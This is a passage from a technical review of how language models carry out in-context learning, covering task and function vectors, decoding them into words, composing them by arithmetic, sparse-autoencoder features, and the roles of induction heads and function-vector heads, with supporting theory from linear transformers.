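The danger is greatest when researchers search for the part of a state that has the largest effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied cases in which a learned part of a hidden state changes the output more than the whole state does. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. When they trained the method to match the effect of the full change of input, instead of to maximize its effect, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend copying the whole state as the standard of comparison, because this involves no learning and transfers only what the network has computed.

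Hendel's group copied the whole state at the last token. Makelov and colleagues note that everything the model has computed at that position has to pass through the running sum. In Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, copying this whole state reversed the model's preference on average, and a direction they found within it passed the test that the feed-forward direction had failed.

More recent evidence also favours whole-state copying. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether successful interventions depend on abnormal neuron activity. After an intervention, the method restricts neurons in later feed-forward blocks to the range they show in normal runs with the same answer. If the answer then loses much of its support, it depended on activity outside that range. In unmodified GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, no successful whole-state patch reached the study's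 threshold for such dependence. Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in the models to test the method. It detected 80–94% of the successes produced by these pathways when they pushed neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The tasks were grammar, pronouns and names, so the result makes an artefact less likely for task vectors but does not rule one out.

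Function vectors have less protection against creating unnatural states. The experimenters choose the heads by their effect on the answer, add up their outputs from several layers and insert the sum after a single layer, so the result may not resemble any state that a real prompt produces. However, nobody trained the vector to produce the answers. It consists of averages from real prompts, and the same heads serve all the tasks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that an unnatural state can seem harmless in some contexts and change behaviour in others, and recommends testing interventions in varied contexts. The tests with 20 formats and ordinary sentences partly do this. They make it unlikely that the vector exploits a quirk of one prompt, but they only show what the vector can do, rather than what the model does without it.

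Hendel and colleagues answer the objection more directly by giving the model real demonstrations of one task and injecting the vector for another. In one test, the prompt demonstrated the next letter of the alphabet (a → b), while the vector came from demonstrations of capital letters (a → A). The later layers still had access to the demonstrations in the prompt. The model did the demonstrated task with an accuracy of 0.92 before the injection, and the injected task with an accuracy of 0.77 after it. With demonstrations of choosing the last item in a list and a vector for choosing the first, these accuracies were 0.95 and 0.78. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, they were 0.96 and 0.95.

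This is good evidence against the idea that the later layers normally find the answer by comparing the query with the demonstrations. If they did, they could have gone on doing so, and changing one hidden state should have made little difference. Instead, the model mostly stopped doing the task in the prompt, so it must rely heavily on the state at the arrow, at least from layer L onwards. The result for lists is less convincing than the other two, because the models often choose the first item even without demonstrations. Erasing the request for the last item might be enough to restore this tendency, whatever the new vector contained. The results for capital letters and "-ing" forms can't be explained this way, because the models almost never produce either unprompted.

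The dummy query shows that the model can work from a state that contains nothing about corn, but not that it does so in an ordinary run, where the early layers have access to the real query while they build the state at the arrow. By layer L, that state might already contain a partial answer, such as a tendency towards "yellow", along with the general request for a colour or in place of it. The later layers would then rely on the arrow just as heavily, and replacing its state would disrupt the task just as much. Replacing the whole state also can't identify which part of it the model needs. That requires leaving the demonstrations and the query in place and disabling only the components thought to carry the task, as later experiments on attention heads do.

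## Reading, adding and mixing task vectors

A task vector from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model is a list of 5,120 numbers. Injecting the vector shows how it affects the model's answers, but not what the numbers encode. The simplest way to find out is to translate the vector into words.

### The words that a vector favours

Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to their task vectors. For French-to-English translation, the 20 highest-ranked tokens in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA included "English", "grammar" and "translate". For the task of giving the previous letter, they included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words appeared in the prompts, so the model must have inferred something about the task that was not stated in the demonstrations.

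The full lists also include tokens unrelated to the task. "Translate" comes sixteenth in its list, which begins with "Mason". On the same task, the list for the largest Pythia model begins with "in", "and" and "m", and contains nothing about languages. Yet the Pythia vector raised accuracy from 14% to 68%, while the more readable LLaMA vector raised it from 25% to 54%.

Function vectors tend to favour typical answers over descriptions of the task. Todd and colleagues found that the vector for capital cities gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals gives "cards" and "stocks". The antonym vector gives words that suggest opposition, such as "lesser" and "negate". The English-French vector gives nonsense, mostly garbled characters and fragments such as "embr".

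A vector's readability is a poor guide to how well it works. The vector for naming an athlete's sport decodes perfectly, into "basketball", "football" and "soccer", but it is one of the few that barely helped GPT-J. The English-French vector decodes into nonsense tokens, yet it brought the model to 44.7%.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found even less readable content in task vectors from newer models. The study covers 12 tasks and six models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Each vector is the average hidden state with demonstrations minus the average without them. Some vectors gave more than 90% accuracy even though their top-ranked tokens were meaningless fragments. On average, correct answers made up between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. The vector for "give the first letter" was a partial exception, since in Llama it favoured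 single characters, though not the right ones.

Nadaf also argues that a vector can lead a model to answers that the logit lens cannot find at any layer. With the vector for capital cities, the base Llama model reached 88% accuracy, but the right token was among the lens's top ten in at most 7.8% of cases with the vector and 5.6% without it. However, the lens test counts the answer only if it is the next token, whereas the accuracy test accepts it anywhere in the next five. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own prediction, so the low figure probably means that the model often wrote something else before the capital. Some of the missing answers were also present in another form, since a small neural network trained to read them from the hidden states succeeded in five of the ten cases where the vector worked and the lens failed.

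### Rebuilding a vector from its words

Todd and colleagues tested directly whether the favoured words are all that a function vector contains. They decoded the vector into a probability for every token, kept the top 100 tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Then they searched for a new vector that decodes to this target distribution Q:

v̂ = argmin_v CE(Q, D(v))

Here D(v) is the distribution that v decodes to, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The search matched the target almost perfectly, so the new vector favours the same 100 words in the same proportions, but it need not share anything else with the original. The researchers also built a version that matches all 50,000 or so tokens. The table shows GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with each vector.

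| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital letters | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, a vector rebuilt from only the top 100 words has almost none of the original's effect. The vectors in the last column match all 50,000 probabilities. GPT-J's hidden states have only 4,096 entries, so that many probabilities fix a vector's direction almost completely. The rebuilt vectors are therefore close to copies of the original, and their better results aren't evidence that the words matter. This would explain why the French vector can be rebuilt so well even though its top-ranked words are nonsense.

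Capital cities are the exception, where the top 100 tokens work better than the full set. The difference is uncertain, because both results varied by 15 points or more between repetitions. A plausible reason for the high score is that 100 tokens can cover a good share of the world's capitals, so a vector that makes all of them more likely leaves the model only to pick the one that fits the country. A list of 100 words could not cover a similar share of antonyms.

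Even for capitals, though, the original vector does more than promote a fixed list of words. When Todd and colleagues added it to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, making it about 110 times as likely. The probability of "London", one of the vector's top words, rose less than fourfold. The log-probabilities of the first tokens of Johannesburg, Durban and Kimberley rose almost as much as that of "Pret", so the vector may represent something broader than "capital", such as "a city in this country". The antonym vector promoted "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" when the query was "static", while "lesser", its top word, became slightly less likely. The vectors' effects depend on the query, as one would expect if later layers use them to select a computation.

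### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a vector represents a task, it might be possible to build a new task by arithmetic, as with "king" and "queen". Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy is the task of repeating the first item (Italy), Last-Copy repeats the last (France), and First-Capital gives the capital of the first (Rome). From the function vectors for these three tasks, they computed one for a fourth, giving the capital of the last country (Paris):

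Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

This should work if each vector is the sum of one part that selects an item and another that says what to do with it. Write F and L for selecting the first and last item, C for copying and K for naming the capital. Then

(L + C) + (F + K) − (F + C) = L + K

In GPT-J, the composed vector produced the right capital in 60% of cases. Accuracy was only 32% with ten demonstrations of Last-Capital itself, and 15% with a function vector taken from those demonstrations. The table compares this with other tasks on the last item. Unlike the earlier function-vector results, these figures count every query, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

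| Task on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations | GPT-J: own vector | GPT-J: composed vector | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations | Llama 2 70B: own vector | Llama 2 70B: composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Capital letter | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| French translation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
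| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because selecting a word and transforming it are separate mechanisms, which different vectors can trigger together. That would explain the successes, but the antonym and French translation tasks also require selecting a word and transforming it, and GPT-J scored only 0.07 and 0.06 on them.

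The strength of the component vectors better explains which compositions worked. On single words, GPT-J's vectors for capital cities and capital letters reached 83.2% and 70.5%, and these are the tasks in the table that composed well. The other four vectors stayed below 50% on single words, and their composed versions stayed below 30%. Results from the larger Llama 2 70B support this explanation, since the composed vector scored within 0.08 of the task's own vector on all eight tasks tested. French translation still failed, but it also failed with the vector taken directly from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations themselves gave 84%. The addition therefore worked about as well as it could, but one function vector failed to convey this task.

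On Last-Capital, the composed vector beat ordinary demonstrations in GPT-J but not in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it scored 0.37, against 0.86 for demonstrations and 0.73 for the task's own vector. GPT-J may be poor at inferring this task from lists, which would make its 32% score with demonstrations easy to beat.

### Algebra between the words of a demonstration

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, look for arithmetic at a lower level, between the words of each pair. They ran six models on six tasks and used principal component analysis to find the 30 directions along which the hidden states varied most. For each direction, they tried to predict the answer's coordinate a from the coordinates of the input word, q, and of the separator between them, s:

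a = αq + βs + γ

The numbers α, β and γ are the same for all examples of a task. For the best three combinations of direction and layer, the formula explained between 65% and 99% of the variation in a, depending on the model and task. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, it explained at most 2%.

The argument that no constant offset can produce antonyms does not apply to this formula. With α = −1 and a fixed separator, the formula turns q into c − q for some constant c, and applying it twice gives back q. A single rule could therefore swap "big" and "small" along one direction.

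The good fit does not show that the model finds its answers this way. The regression uses words from demonstrations, where the prompt already contains the answer and the model doesn't have to produce it. Neighbouring tokens may also share a coordinate for reasons unrelated to the task, such as their position in the prompt, and shuffling the answers would also destroy that match. Three coordinates are far too few to pick out one word from tens of thousands.

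Lee and Vijayan therefore intervened on four of the models. At the last separator, they doubled the state's components along the three best-fitting directions in five middle layers. This changed the answer in at least 96% of cases in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, while changes of the same size along the three worst-fitting directions did so in at most 25%. In Gemma 3, doubling the components along the best-fitting directions changed about 70% of answers about sports and capital cities. For matching products to companies, it changed only 9%, compared with 6% for the worst-fitting directions. In most of these cases, the model depends on the best-fitting directions. But the test counts any change of answer, so it cannot show that the model uses these directions to compute the right answer by addition.

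### Prompts that demonstrate several tasks

A prompt can also contain demonstrations of different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 examples of each task in random order. One such mixture combined naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing the country's name in uppercase. Given a new country, the models they tested often assigned substantial probability to more than one of the correct answers, which the paper calls task superposition. The probabilities did not always match each task's share of the examples. When a prompt contained equal numbers of sums answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, Llama 3 70B gave one answer a probability of 0.52 and the other three between 0.11 and 0.22.

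Models can divide their probability between two tasks without having seen mixed prompts in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from scratch to return one character from a string of eight, and all the examples in each training prompt used the same position. When they mixed examples for the second and sixth positions in one prompt, the model divided its probability between the two answers roughly in proportion to the number of examples for each.

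Xiong and colleagues see this as support for the Bayesian account, in which the model averages its answers over possible tasks. The result fits the averaging, but it fits the usual way of computing the weights less well. Suppose each prompt has one task and each demonstration has a 1% chance of being wrong. After 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, the odds for the first are 99^(12−8), or about 96 million to one, so the second should get almost no weight. A proportional split makes sense if the weights are computed as though each demonstration could come from a different task, or if the model simply averages what the demonstrations suggest. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can do this simpler averaging by checking which task each example fits and averaging the results.

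Inside Llama 3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors for the single tasks. With equal numbers of examples from two tasks, they were near the middle of the line connecting the two. This was in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, so the vectors could still differ in other directions. The researchers therefore also built mixtures themselves,

V = λV_1 + (1 − λ)V_2

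and injected them into prompts without demonstrations. One of these experiments comes close to the test of a vector halfway between two languages. The tasks were to write a number in German and in Italian. For most mixtures, the German and Italian words were the two most likely outputs, as the Bayesian account predicts, and there was no sign of the intermediate procedure that Chollet's continuous database would suggest. However, other outputs together received a large share of the probability, much more than with real mixed prompts, and the balance between the two languages followed λ less closely. Mixing the vectors therefore explains only part of what the model does with mixed demonstrations.

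The superposition also ends quickly when the model writes a longer answer. Once it has produced the first token, it tends to continue with the task that token fits. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse.

### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

A translation vector might contain separate parts for "translate" and "into French". Sparse autoencoders can help look for such parts by breaking a hidden state down into a few active features out of many. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the autoencoder rebuilds the state by adding up the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths.

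Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used this method mainly on Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model with 18 layers. Feeding a task vector directly into the autoencoder gave poor results. A task vector is an average over many prompts, unlike the single states that the autoencoder learned from, and most of the resulting features had nothing to do with the task. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature strengths θ to minimise

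L = L_NLL(θ) + λ Σ_i |θ_i|

The first term is the model's prediction error on the task with the rebuilt vector injected, and the second penalises using many features. This typically removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect.

Optimising for effect risks finding directions the model does not normally use. The risk is smaller here because the features come from an autoencoder trained without reference to these tasks, and many are active in ordinary text where one would expect. One antonym feature is active on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite. The researchers call such features task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8% of their total activation falls on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer.

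They also found task-detection features, which respond to completed examples of a task, with 96.8% of their activation falling on the answers in the demonstrations. Injecting a single feature of either type usually improved performance on one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation was an exception, because tasks that translate out of English shared one execution feature for translating into a foreign language and needed another to specify which language. This fits the behaviour of GPT-J's French vector, which sometimes made the model continue in French after it had translated the word. Translation is also a concrete example of a task whose vector is a sum of meaningful parts.

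To test whether the two types are connected, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features for a task and measured the execution features. For most tasks, the execution features became much less active. The connection was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for producing the "-ing" form of a verb. The researchers kept the attention patterns (how much each head drew on each position) fixed, so the drop came from a change in the information that the heads and feed-forward blocks passed on. But the pairs of features are only part of the mechanism. In a separate test on the middle and late layers, the researchers had to keep about 500 combinations of feature and token type to preserve 60% of the model's performance on a task.

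## Which attention heads and which examples build the vector

Function vectors come from a few attention heads, but the injection experiments did not establish whether a model needs those heads when it has real demonstrations. An older explanation attributes in-context learning mainly to induction heads, which copy from earlier in the prompt. Researchers can compare the two explanations by disabling each group of heads and measuring which abilities the model loses.

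### The case for induction heads

An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The earlier head has already added information to the position of "Dursley" that the previous token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

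Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In addition to literal copying, they described a looser version of the same mechanism that could match the current token to a similar one earlier in the text and continue in a similar way.

To measure in-context learning, they used the model's loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that makes good use of context should find late tokens easier to predict than early ones, so they compared the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens:

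D = L_50 − L_500

They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, D rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. At a D of 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The models became better at predicting repeated names, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a text that had so far contained only "Mrs Dursley".

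One-layer models, in which no head can use another head's output, showed neither change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction, D also rose in one-layer models, and it rose earlier in deeper models. In small models without feed-forward blocks, disabling the induction heads removed almost all the improvement.

The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them. They found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and could also match more abstract patterns. In one test, the prompt consisted of lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stood for a combination of categories (a month and a fruit, or a colour and a fruit). One head directed about 65% of its attention to the labels of earlier lines with the right combination. However, the right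 label was already in the prompt and only needed copying, unlike "Yellow" in the prompt about corn. Olsson and colleagues also warned that the abrupt change might be when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, in which case induction heads would be only one of several mechanisms that appear together.

### Disabling one group and sparing the other

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that induction would predict. The function-vector score was the causal indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used,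 averaged over many tasks. They classified the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because two random groups, each containing 2% of the heads, would share only 2% of their members on average. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head. The scores are also correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Disabling the strongest induction heads may therefore also disable some heads that carry the task.

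To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score when they disabled induction heads, and the top 2% by induction score when they disabled function-vector heads. They disabled between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. They computed the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, to avoid choosing and testing heads on the same tasks. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations.

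Disabling induction heads, including any that were also function-vector heads, reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads but less than disabling function-vector heads. When function-vector heads were left intact, disabling induction heads in models above one billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two groups' effects widened with model size.

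The exception was the 70-million-parameter Pythia, where both groups had similar effects on accuracy. Its function-vector scores were very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. Results from very small models may therefore be a poor guide to the mechanism in larger ones.

The comparison favours function-vector heads because their score measures how much a head helps the model give right answers in prompts with demonstrations, which is close to what the accuracy test measures. The induction score only describes an attention pattern on random tokens. Using separate tasks does not remove this advantage, but the advantage cannot explain why disabling induction heads lowered accuracy hardly more than disabling random heads did.

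The model loses much of its accuracy without the function-vector heads, even when the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so it relies on these heads in ordinary runs.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test on three newly trained models. One was an ordinary transformer with three billion parameters, one grew during training as the researchers duplicated groups of its layers, and one ran a block of its layers twice on every prompt. In all three, disabling function-vector heads reduced performance on prompts with demonstrations more than disabling induction heads did. But when the researchers disabled larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

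In the grown model, this may result from copying, because ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. The importance of induction heads thus depends partly on how a network acquires its layers.

### Why the loss difference favours induction heads

Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the fall in loss, which they knew was not the same as success on demonstrated tasks. They chose it because it did not depend on a particular selection of tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced D more than disabling function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

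Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, and copying makes these easier to predict late in a document. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) measured D only at positions where copying a repeated pair of tokens could not give the right answer. The sudden rise in D during training disappeared, so most of the original rise reflected copying, the task that defines induction heads.

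The subtraction in D adds a further bias. Kapl and colleagues disabled 9% of heads and measured the damage at each position in the text. Disabling function-vector heads increased the loss by an amount that soon levelled off, whereas the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, so D is 0.4. An ablation that adds 0.3 at both positions leaves D at 0.4, while one that adds only 0.1 at token 50 and 0.2 at token 500 reduces D to 0.3. The less harmful ablation therefore looks more important when measured by D. The ordinary model in the study followed much the same pattern, since disabling function-vector heads did more damage than disabling induction heads at nearly all positions.

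### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each Pythia model's training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

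Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction serves as a stepping stone, a simple way of using context that the model learns first and that some heads later replace with a more effective mechanism. This would explain the order of events, but not the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. They also consider that the changing heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve both. This is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which disabling function-vector heads that were not top induction heads still substantially hurt performance.

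Function-vector heads may appear late in training partly because the model must first learn the facts that the tasks require. A head scores well only if its output makes the right answer more likely, and no head can do much to make "Paris" more likely as the capital of France if the model hasn't learned that fact. Accuracy with demonstrations began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector scores rose, so something other than strong function-vector heads must have supported the early improvement.

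Falling induction scores are also common among heads in general. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about one billion parameters and found that the set of induction heads changed substantially during training, and that some of the dominant heads lost the induction pattern. So a head that stops doing induction is not necessarily becoming a function-vector head.

Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier repetition, which was 31.7% of the text. This left little training signal for induction. Only one of this model's 128 heads ever exceeded an induction score of 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3%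 of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. A control model trained with the loss ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the poor copying.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both fully trained models five demonstrations of each of 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce rather than pick out of the query. The normal model averaged 20.6%, and the model with little induction averaged 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in the demonstrations by chance. When they excluded demonstrations with the same answer as the query, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the model with little induction rose to 22.1%. Both models learned to do these tasks at similar points in training. Function-vector heads still formed in the model with little induction, and its performance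 still depended on them.

This counts against the idea that a model must first develop many strong induction heads. Induction could still play a smaller role, because one strong head and several weaker ones remained. Both models also did poorly on many of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about the harder ones.

### How the demonstrations add up

At the last token, a function-vector head mixes information from earlier positions. If its attention weights were fixed, its output would be an exact sum of one contribution from each demonstration and one from the rest of the prompt. But the head recomputes these weights for every prompt, so the contributions could interact in complicated ways.

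Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured these contributions in six models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. Instead of averaging over many prompts, they computed a separate function vector for each one. To isolate demonstration number i, they ran the prompt again and let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. This gave a vector v_i. They then looked for weights that would rebuild the full vector v:

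v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

The weights had to be the same for a whole batch of prompts from one task, so the first demonstration always received w_1, whatever it contained. In Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones and explained at least 87.5% of their variation. Injecting them into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the real vectors' effect. In a smaller test with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the rebuilt vectors gave 82% to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy.

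Much of this close fit comes from what all demonstrations of a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the vectors using the v_i from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80–0.85, and the rebuilt vectors explained 70–80% of the variation. The particular demonstrations in a prompt account only for the improvement beyond that level. When the researchers shuffled the coordinates of each v_i and flipped some of their signs, the similarity fell almost to zero.

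The contributions are not completely independent either. In a normal run, the fourth demonstration can attend to the first three, so v_4 may already include information about them. Wang and colleagues therefore blocked attention between demonstrations and repeated the experiment, and simple addition still worked well.

Additivity alone does not show whether a model looks up a stored task or learns one from the prompt, because a step of gradient descent also produces a sum over examples. But in the usual gradient-descent account, each example counts in proportion to its similarity to the query, which changes from prompt to prompt. Weights shared across prompts cannot capture these changes, yet they rebuild most of the vector, so similarity to the query can have only a limited influence on how these heads combine the demonstrations. The nearly additive result also fits the mixed prompts that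 Xiong and colleagues studied, where the vector lay between those for the separate tasks.

### Demonstrations that settle the task

The demonstration "let → let" is ambiguous because it fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", whereas "make → made" is informative because it rules out repetition. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for each informative one. The table shows the weights for five demonstrations in Gemma 2 2B. In the past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth were informative.

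| Task | Attention between demonstrations | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | Blocked | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capital cities | Normal | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, partly ambiguous | Blocked | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, partly ambiguous | Normal | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When attention between demonstrations is blocked, later demonstrations generally get more weight, although the two informative ones already have some advantage and provide 46% of the total. In the normal run, their share rises to about 77%. Information passed between demonstrations evidently helps the heads give more weight to the ones that identify the task. A Bayesian learner would also give these examples most of the weight.

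The heads could improve the vector by dividing their attention better or by collecting better information from the same places. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues combined the attention from a normal run with the content from a blocked run, and vice versa. They tested 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of demonstrations and order. Using attention from the normal run raised the vector's accuracy by at least five percentage points, on average, in 146 combinations, while using content from the normal run did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, the gains were smaller, and in 48 of 90 combinations neither change raised accuracy by five points.

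The query could also affect this division of attention, and therefore the vector. Wang and colleagues computed the last token's attention from a prompt with either the demonstrations or the query replaced, and kept the rest of the computation from the original prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations moved attention away from the informative ones and reduced the vector's accuracy. Replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations, and accuracy fell less.

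Capitalising words was the exception. In that task, the example "Jupiter → Jupiter" is ambiguous, unlike "indigo → Indigo", and replacing the query disrupted the choice between them more than changing the demonstrations did. The query also mattered more for ordinary prompts about capital cities, while the demonstrations mattered more for ordinary past-tense prompts. The vector's dependence on the query therefore varies by task, even among tasks with one-word answers.

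## What theory and small trained models predict

Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is nearly a weighted sum of contributions from the demonstrations. If so, it can only convey information that the sum preserves. Several groups have predicted which tasks a single vector can convey, either by analyzing transformers simple enough for exact calculation or by training small ones on artificial tasks. Researchers have tested one of these predictions on real language models.

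### Gradient descent in a linear transformer

The simplest version of the problem replaces words with vectors and tasks with matrices. Each prompt uses a different random matrix W, and its demonstrations are pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = W x_i. The network has to predict W x for a new x. It cannot have stored W, so it must estimate it from the pairs.

Gradient descent is one way to do this. If it starts from W = 0 and uses the squared error on the n demonstrations, its first step gives

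W_1 = (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i^T

where η is the step size and y_i x_i^T is the matrix of all products between an entry of y_i and an entry of x_i. Applied to the query, W_1 returns (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x), which is the key-value form of gradient descent, with the inputs as keys and the answers as values.

An attention head does almost the same thing, since it also uses dot products to weight earlier positions. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which normally turns these weights into proportions. Without the softmax, a single layer can carry out the gradient step exactly, and additional layers can carry out more steps.

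### A task vector as a blended demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use linear transformers to argue that a task vector acts as a single demonstration made from the original ones. They first called this the Linear Combination Conjecture, because the single demonstration was a weighted sum of the originals. The 2026 version calls it, more loosely, "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the vector as "distilled" from the originals.

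Their prompts have three positions per demonstration: x_i, an arrow and y_i. In the solution they analyse, the first layer copies each input to the position of its answer, so that the pair sits together, and each arrow collects a weighted sum of the pairs. If X and Y are the matrices whose columns are the inputs and the answers, and b is the list of weights, the state at the last arrow contains

Xb = Σ_i b_i x_i and Yb = Σ_i b_i y_i

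The blended state at the arrow has the same form as a real demonstration, with an input and an answer. If "France → Paris" and "Italy → Rome" had equal weights, the input would be half France and half Italy, and the answer would be half Paris and half Rome. When the researchers inject this state into a prompt that contains only a query, the remaining layers process the prompt as if it had one demonstration.

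It is less clear why a network would form such sums. In the linear model they do not improve predictions, and networks trained with arrows in the prompt did about as well as networks trained without them. Dong and colleagues prove that the sums become useful if training randomly deletes tokens, because they act as a spare copy of the demonstrations. When each position can draw only on earlier ones, the best weights decline from the latest demonstration to the earliest. Dong and colleagues report the same trend in real models. Wang and colleagues saw it in Gemma 2 when they blocked attention between demonstrations, but not in normal runs. Language models are often trained without random deletion, and the suggestion that position encodings and normalisation have a similar effect is a guess.

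The main theorem also shows only that training could settle on solutions with task vectors, not that it will, since it proves only that the gradient of the error can be made to vanish among such solutions. In their simulations, Dong and colleagues fixed the form of several weight matrices in advance and kept the best of 40 training runs.

Some evidence suggests that real models follow the same steps. Dong and colleagues computed how strongly each attention link affected the prediction error. The links that mattered ran from inputs to their answers in earlier layers, and from the demonstrations to the final arrow in later ones, just before the layer where injection worked best.

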